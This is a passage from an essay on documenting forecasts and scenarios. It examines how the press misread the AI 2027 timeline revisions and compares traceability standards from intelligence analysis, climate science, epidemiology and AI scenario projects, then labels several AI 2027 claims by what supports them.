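This comparison set the team's old mode against the new model's output at Lifland's median inputs, so the two figures differed in both the statistic and whose estimates they used. In its clarification, the AI Futures Project says that the Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post made this comparison, and that the Washington Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians.

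| Comparison | April 2025 | New date | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newspapers': most likely year, then a run at Lifland's median inputs | 2027 | Early 2030s | Several years |
| Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | Late 2029 | Nearly two years |
| Lifland's median | 2030 | Early 2032 | About two years |
| Old and new models, both run at Lifland's median inputs | January 2027 or September 2028 | December 2031 | 3 to 5 years |

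The last row shows that a delay of that size fairly described the change in the model, which partly excuses the reporters. But it misrepresented the change in Kokotajlo's opinion, because he had never relied on the old model's output alone.

Readers could easily miss that the default dates on the model's website were Lifland's rather than Kokotajlo's, because Kokotajlo was the public face of *AI 2027* and the site said whose dates they were only in an explanation in the top left corner.

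Caveats had been available from the start. Astral Codex Ten launched the story under the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and Kokotajlo wrote in a launch note that the team was "highly uncertain, of course". He had also explained the difference between his mode and his median to a New York Times journalist, and had not expected people to make so much of it. Six weeks before the Guardian's story, the team added a paragraph to the *AI 2027* website stressing that it had never been confident of 2027.

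The Guardian's article includes some of these caveats. It mentions that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines, and it quotes Kokotajlo saying "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published". A careful reader could have worked out from this that the change was smaller than it seemed. Inc's headline went further and claimed that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of humanity in 2027, although in the story that happens in 2030 and in only one of the two endings.

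Well-informed readers made the same mistake. In a comment to the AI Futures Project, a reader who praised the new model's depth described the change as a shift in the median from 2027 to 2031. One of Lifland's co-authors replied that "for me the shift is more like from 2027 to 2029". Even that reply starts from 2027, which was the median in some runs of the old model but was not the median of anyone's all-things-considered forecast. In August 2026 the host of the AXRP podcast still asked Lifland whether the story was meant to be a plausible outcome, the most likely one or the median one.

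The team changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's inputs and published a table that lists the most likely year, the median and the result at median inputs separately for each milestone. The team also added a link to the clarification in the model's announcement. A reader of the clarification suggested adopting a fixed vocabulary for probabilities, but Budescu's results suggest that such words would need numbers beside them. The newspapers had compared dates that looked alike but meant different things, rather than misunderstanding a word like "likely". The table helps readers who find it avoid this mistake.

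The new default corrects the attribution, but visitors still see one person's date first. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder were still more than two years apart.

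## Documentation that shows what supports each claim

The newspapers that compared *AI 2027*'s most likely year with a later model's output needed to know which statistic each date represented and whose estimate it used. Readers need similar information about the rest of a story. If it mentions a fourfold speedup, they should be able to find out whether a model produced the figure, one author guessed it, or someone invented it to make the plot specific. Intelligence agencies, climate scientists and epidemiologists have written rules for documenting this.

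### What an outsider has to be able to trace

Kosow calls a scenario traceable if someone can follow what its makers did and how they reached the result. The makers therefore have to disclose their guesses, errors and detours as well as summarize their method. Edward Parson, whom Kosow quotes, treats traceability as a substitute for taking part. People who helped build a scenario know where it is weak, but everyone else needs an account that includes "areas of weakness, low confidence and disagreement" before they can decide whether to use it.

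Kosow divides traceability into four parts and scored the German and Peruvian projects on each, from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high).

| What an outsider should be able to trace | Germany 2030 | Lima's water |
|---|---|---|
| Which future developments the makers considered | 5 | 5 |
| How they thought one development affects another | 2 for outsiders, 6 for the project's method experts | The same |
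| Why each scenario combines the developments it does | 3 for outsiders, 6 for the project's method experts | The same |
| Why they chose this set of scenarios and not another | 3, for experts only | 1, for the project's own experts only |

The scores come from one researcher and cover two projects, but the pattern is easy to explain. A team can simply list its assumptions, but the reasons that connect them tend to disappear when somebody turns the list into a story, and the discarded alternatives never appear. Even the projects' own modellers had trouble following the parts their colleagues made.

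Models are not necessarily easier to trace than narratives. Kosow cites a study by Jeroen van der Sluijs, who found that even publicly available models rest on hundreds of implicit assumptions, often only partly documented. Kemp-Benedict hopes that combining a story with a model will force the writers to define their terms, but Kosow thinks it could equally well combine what is unclear in each.

Most of the people Kosow interviewed did not care much about traceability. They may have judged the scenarios by usefulness, which the study did not measure. This suggests that documentation works best when readers come across it without looking for it.

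### What the existing rules demand

The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires American intelligence analysts to distinguish the information they have from their assumptions and judgements. If an argument depends on an assumption, they have to state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong. They also have to explain how a new judgement differs from earlier ones.

Under this rule, the documentation for the first *AI 2027* timelines model would have had to state that its fast-growth case assumes each doubling of AIs' time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. It would also have had to state that, with Lifland's middle inputs and without AI's help with research, dropping this assumption moves the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder from mid-2028 to mid-2031.

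*Better Together* (Marcoci et al., 2019) tested whether people can reliably judge compliance with the directive. Fifteen raters used the directive's criteria to score 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual raters agreed poorly, even after training, but group averages were reliable, and the researchers recommended at least three raters per report. The study didn't test whether reports that meet the criteria are more accurate.

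IPCC authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among sources as low, medium or high. They combine the two into a level of confidence, and add a probability term such as "likely" if they can quantify the uncertainty. The IPCC's guidance note (Mastrandrea et al., 2010) also asks them to explain the rating in the chapter, in a "traceable account".

A confidence rating needs an account of the evidence behind it because "medium confidence" can mean that a few studies agree or that many studies conflict. More studies would probably help in the first case, while the second may need a different kind of study. Findings in the IPCC's summaries end with the numbers of the supporting chapter sections, so a reader can find the relevant pages. For each key message, the US National Climate Assessment prints a separate passage on the evidence, the main uncertainties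 and the reasons for the rating.

Compliance was inconsistent at first. The InterAcademy Council (2010), a body set up by the world's science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures and found that the 2007 report assigned high confidence to some statements supported by little evidence.

*Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett et al., 2021) presents EPIFORGE, a 19-item checklist that covers a forecast's purpose, data, model assumptions and method of measuring accuracy. Authors following it must state whether they made the forecast in real time or afterwards, and must share their code or explain why they can't. They must also summarise the results and their uncertainty in non-technical language, where a model's claims are most easily overstated.

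In *An evaluation of prospective COVID-19 modelling studies in the USA*, Nixon and colleagues (2022) reviewed 136 papers and found that 25% did not evaluate the model's performance, 36% did not state its limitations and 50% did not express uncertainty. They recommend the EPIFORGE checklist as a remedy. Their figures show the need for a checklist but do not show whether EPIFORGE works.

EPIFORGE doesn't cover storylines. *Raising awareness in model-based energy scenario studies* (Cao et al., 2016) provides a checklist for energy studies that combine storylines with models. It covers the data, assumptions, model and conclusions. Authors have to explain how they built their storylines, what they did to the model's output afterwards, and how their recommendations follow from the results. Storylines and models usually start to disagree at these points. However, the checklist records only whether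 an explanation exists, so a completed one doesn't show that the explanations are good.

The British government's guide to checking analysis, the Government Analysis Function's *The Aqua Book* (2025), grew out of a review of modelling by Nicholas Macpherson, then the Treasury's top official, after errors had led ministers to cancel a rail franchise competition in 2012. The current edition came out on 1 July 2025, ten years after the first. Under the guide, different people should commission, do and check an analysis, analysts should record their assumptions, and the checking should be in proportion to what is at stake. In the Government Actuary's Department's *How we wrote the AQuA Book* (2025), one of the guide's writers lists transparency about assumptions and uncertainty among its aims. The guide is mainly for people inside government, so outsiders can judge compliance only if a department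 publishes its records. The *AI 2027* timelines model lacked the separate check that the guide recommends, since hardly anyone who received the draft looked at it.

The Bank of England has changed what it publishes since the Bernanke review. In May 2025 it printed two illustrative scenarios beside its central forecast. In one, uncertainty makes households and firms cautious, which lowers inflation. In the other, prices and wages keep pushing each other up, so inflation lasts longer. Later that year the Bank also began to publish a statement from each member of its interest-rate committee, under that member's name. Readers can now see which risks worry each member. Lifland and Jurkovic similarly printed each forecaster's dates separately. It is too early to know whether the Bank's changes have made its forecasts more accurate or easier to understand.

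### How three AI scenario projects label themselves

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* ends with a reminder that it is a forecast, not a recommendation. The project calls its other story, *AI 2040*, "a recommendation, not a prediction", but adds that the plan is plausible enough to aim for.

A label on a whole work may not fit every claim in it. *AI 2040* is a recommendation, but its announcement also forecasts that, without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments, superintelligence would have arrived "in 2030, to be precise". In a comment, a reader quoted a footnote that begins "According to our economic model" and puts world GDP growth in the 2030s at "roughly 200x orders of magnitude". That would be a factor of 1 followed by 200 zeros, and the slip is easy to see because the same footnote has average wealth rising about 200-fold. Because the footnote attributes its figure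 to a model, readers also know where to look for the correct one.

Another comment asks the team to list its political assumptions. The commenter thinks the plan assumes that by 2028 politicians will have accepted the AI safety community's account of a race with China, and that it omits the possibility of the American government taking over the AI companies. A plan can recommend an unlikely future, but readers need to know what has to go right for it to work.

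The UK Government Office for Science took the opposite approach in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which presents five futures, from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off". It states that they are not predictions, that their likelihood is outside the report's scope, and that they include no policy intervention by the UK government. The last condition is especially useful because officials want to test their own policies against the scenarios, and the results would be muddled if the scenarios already included government interventions.

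GO-Science also explains how it chose the original scenarios in 2023. It identified five critical uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. Analysts eliminated the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the final five. The new edition adds labour displacement as a sixth uncertainty, because the old version had mixed up how widely people use AI with what it does to their jobs.

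The forecasts are in the report's key findings, where GO-Science writes that AI's capabilities "will continue to increase" and that gains from AI are expected to become the main source of British productivity growth. But in Slow Burn, AI brings only a minimal economic uplift. Both could be true if nothing else raised productivity much either. Still, the finding reads like an expectation about the real world, and the disclaimer about predictions covers only the scenarios. The foreword also expresses the hope that the scenarios will become a "shared baseline" across government, and the word "baseline" caused trouble for RCP8.5.

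CFG, the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, comes closest to Kosow's standard. It describes its method page as "a transparent record" of how it combined formal tools with judgement. CFG started with 25 factors that might shape advanced AI and kept 9. The page lists 13 of the 16 dropped factors, with a reason for each, but omits the other three. For example, CFG dropped job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes, which another factor partly captures. CFG also gives April 2025 as the cut-off date for its content.

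CFG then treated each of the nine factors as either happening or not, which makes 512 combinations (2^9), and discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It explains four exclusions:

- AI research is not automated, and nobody has solved the problem of aligning very capable AI (less important in that case).
- One developer is a year ahead of everyone, America's lead over China is narrow, and there is no international agreement.
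- Powerful AI models are free to download, and nobody misuses them on a large scale (plausible, but less relevant to policymakers).
- America and China are in an all-out AI race, although AI research is not automated.

Together these exclusions leave 210 combinations. A reader who thinks that governments might race well before AI can automate research can see which futures to put back. Beside the exclusion about downloadable models, CFG mistakenly prints the code for the opposite case, in which safeguards fail. Readers can tell which case CFG meant because it also gives its reason for the exclusion.

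The steps after that are less well documented. CFG grouped the roughly 210 combinations into about ten types through internal discussion of which were "must-have" scenarios. Kosow's two projects also scored lowest on explaining the choice of the final set. GO-Science's vote is easier to report than a discussion, but the count doesn't show why the experts preferred those five.

### Six claims from *AI 2027*

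Neither GO-Science nor CFG labels individual sentences by what supports them. Readers can do this for *AI 2027* because Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote so many notes. Four labels cover most cases. "Model output" means that a figure follows from a calculation with fairly well-grounded inputs. A second label is for calculations whose results depend mainly on a number somebody estimated. "Judgemental adjustment" means that the authors replaced a model's figure with their own view, and "illustrative detail" means that they added a detail because they needed something specific.

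| Claim in the story | Label | Passage that supports the label |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's new data centres can train an AI with 10^28 operations | Model output | A note gives a training time of 150 days and points to the compute supplement |
| 200,000 copies of Agent-3 run at 30 times human speed | Model output resting mainly on a judged parameter | A note assumes that Agent-3 needs as much computing as a model with about 10 trillion parameters does today, and gets 6% of the company's computing power |
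| A superhuman AI researcher arrives in September 2027 | Model output resting mainly on a judged parameter | The takeoff supplement estimates how long humans alone would need, with a range of 1.5 to 10 years |
| Agent-3 makes algorithms improve four times as fast | Judgemental adjustment | A note calls the figure "our uncertain best guess" |
| The superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 | Judgemental adjustment | An appendix extends a trend to that month, but the published models' medians are later |
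| The Pentagon hires OpenBrain through a particular type of contract | Illustrative detail | A note says the team chose it "for the sake of concreteness" |

The claim that OpenBrain's data centres could perform 10^28 operations in 150 days is easy to check. The story gives OpenBrain the equivalent of 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips in late 2025. Each would have to perform about 310 trillion operations a second, roughly a third of an H100's rated speed, which is believable. The story also describes 10^28 operations as a thousand times what GPT-4 needed, but by its own figure for GPT-4, 2 × 10^25, it is 500 times.

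The number of copies involves more guesswork, since nobody knew how large an AI of 2027 would be. Here, too, readers can use the note to find a problem. In the story, the 200,000 copies are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, or four copies per coder. But the ratio in the note is roughly eight copies per coder, which would make them equivalent to only 25,000 coders.

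The September date comes from the AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, which gives a 15% chance that the superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. Otherwise, getting from one to the other would take humans alone about four years. In the story it takes six months because AI speeds up the work by a factor of 4 in March, 10 in June and 25 in August. Holding each figure until the next one gives 57 months of human-only progress by September (3 × 4 + 2 × 10 + 1 × 25), more than the 48 required. If the speedup had stayed at 4, the step would have lasted until March 2028. The date therefore depends mainly on how fast the speedup grows, which nobody could measure.

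The story's fourfold speedup is the lowest of four figures for the same milestone. The *Takeoff Forecast* uses 5, and in the timelines supplement Jurkovic estimates 5.5 and Lifland 8.5. The main text attributes the story's figure to bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding labour, but neither the text nor the note explains why it differs from the figures in the supplements.

"Judgemental adjustment" fits the March date only loosely, because Kokotajlo's judgement came before the published model and there was no model output to adjust. "Judgement, checked against a model" would be more accurate. The title of the appendix, "Why we forecast a superhuman coder in early 2027", doesn't indicate this order. The appendix describes how, if the trend in time horizons keeps accelerating, AIs could by March 2027 do work that takes a skilled human years, and most readers would assume the date came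 from that extrapolation.

The note on the Pentagon contract is a good example of how to label a detail. The team names the type of contract and its priority rating, then says it is "not at all confident" that this arrangement is the most likely. Without the note, the jargon would have made the claim look well researched.

Some passages need more than one label. An appendix on the theft of OpenBrain's AI describes spies copying a 2.5-terabyte file in 25 pieces of 100 gigabytes, each from a different server and slowly enough to avoid notice. The arithmetic is correct, since each piece would transfer in about two minutes at just under a gigabyte a second, but it shows only that such a theft is physically possible. The claim that China would attempt it and succeed in February 2027 is a judgement, and the 25 servers are an illustration.

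### What readers could not tell in April 2025

A careful reader in April 2025 could have correctly labelled the contract, the number of copies and the fourfold speedup, because the notes on them were already available. The origin of the March date was much harder to find. The front page listed trend extrapolations, wargames and expert feedback as influences, but not which came first or which claims each shaped.

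Appendix C gives some indication of how well supported different parts of the scenario are. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that everything up to the end of 2026 is "substantially more grounded" than what follows, because it mostly extends straight lines on a graph. They describe the pace of events during 2027 as roughly their median guess, but think it could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster, so that year's events could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

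The team used a median for the pace of the story's central year and a mode for the year itself. This choice is defensible, because the takeoff forecast estimates what would follow if the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027. But a reader who saw "median guess" in the appendix in April could easily have applied it to the date as well, because the team did not explain on the front page that the year was a mode until that November.

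The reasons for some inputs were also missing. Lifland and Jurkovic explain at some length why growth in time horizons might accelerate, but not why each doubling should take 10% less time instead of 5% or 20%. The assumption is visible, but an outsider had no basis for judging it.

The team is already forgetting some of what it didn't record. When asked on AXRP in 2026 why the story has two endings, Lifland had to try to remember the main reasons. He also couldn't recall exactly what probability the team had given to the goals it chose for the AIs in the story. The team could have preserved both by writing a sentence about them during drafting.

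The team's descriptions also encouraged readers to assume that the research supported everything equally. On its website, the team describes the story as "a research-backed AI scenario forecast". In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander regretted that many people had missed the supplements, which he thought turned a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution". "Research-backed" is a fair description of the computing figures, but not of details such as the Pentagon contract.

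### What the labels would cost

Labeling claims makes a report longer, but it would have added relatively little to *AI 2027*, whose printed version already has more than a hundred numbered notes and appendices lettered A to W. Most of the extra work would have been agreeing on the labels. Kokotajlo might have called March 2027 his median when the drafting began, while Lifland would have called it an early but possible date. That disagreement is worth printing, but a team under deadline might prefer to avoid it.

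Detailed documentation can also make guesses look like measurements. Lifland estimated that it would take 6.9 months of progress to make a superhuman coder fast and cheap enough. According to his notes, he started with a range of 0.2 to 3 years, then widened it "for good measure" to 0.1 to 4 years, which he entered as 1 to 48 months. The model's middle estimate is the square root of the product of the two ends, which is 6.9 months. The original range would have given 9.3 months, so although he widened it only to express more uncertainty, he also shortened the middle estimate by more than two months. A reader who sees only "6.9" will probably imagine a much more exact calculation. It would be more honest to write "about 7 months, a guess" and make the full reasoning available to anyone who wants it.

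The label "model output" can also make a number seem more reliable than it is, because it describes only where the number came from. The bug in the timelines code affected numbers that did come from the model. The IPCC avoids this problem by rating confidence separately, and a story could include such ratings for its few most important claims.

Authors can also abuse the word "illustrative". If they decide after the fact which details were only illustrations, they can relabel any failed prediction as one. The labels therefore have to be in the first published version, with a date, like the rest of a version record.

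Lifland worried that a prominent disclaimer would lead people outside his circle to dismiss useful work. The best evidence is fairly reassuring. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. People noticed when a figure was presented as uncertain, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of a numerical range. These figures described the present, such as unemployment, and readers may lose more trust when a forecast of superhuman AI is presented as uncertain.

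The worry is more justified for a general disclaimer than for labels on individual claims. In December 2025 the team added a sentence about intuitive judgement to the timelines supplement, and it applies equally to an AI's time horizon measured by METR and to a range widened to be safe. A sceptic who reads only that sentence has no reason to trust the measurement more than the range, and may reject both.
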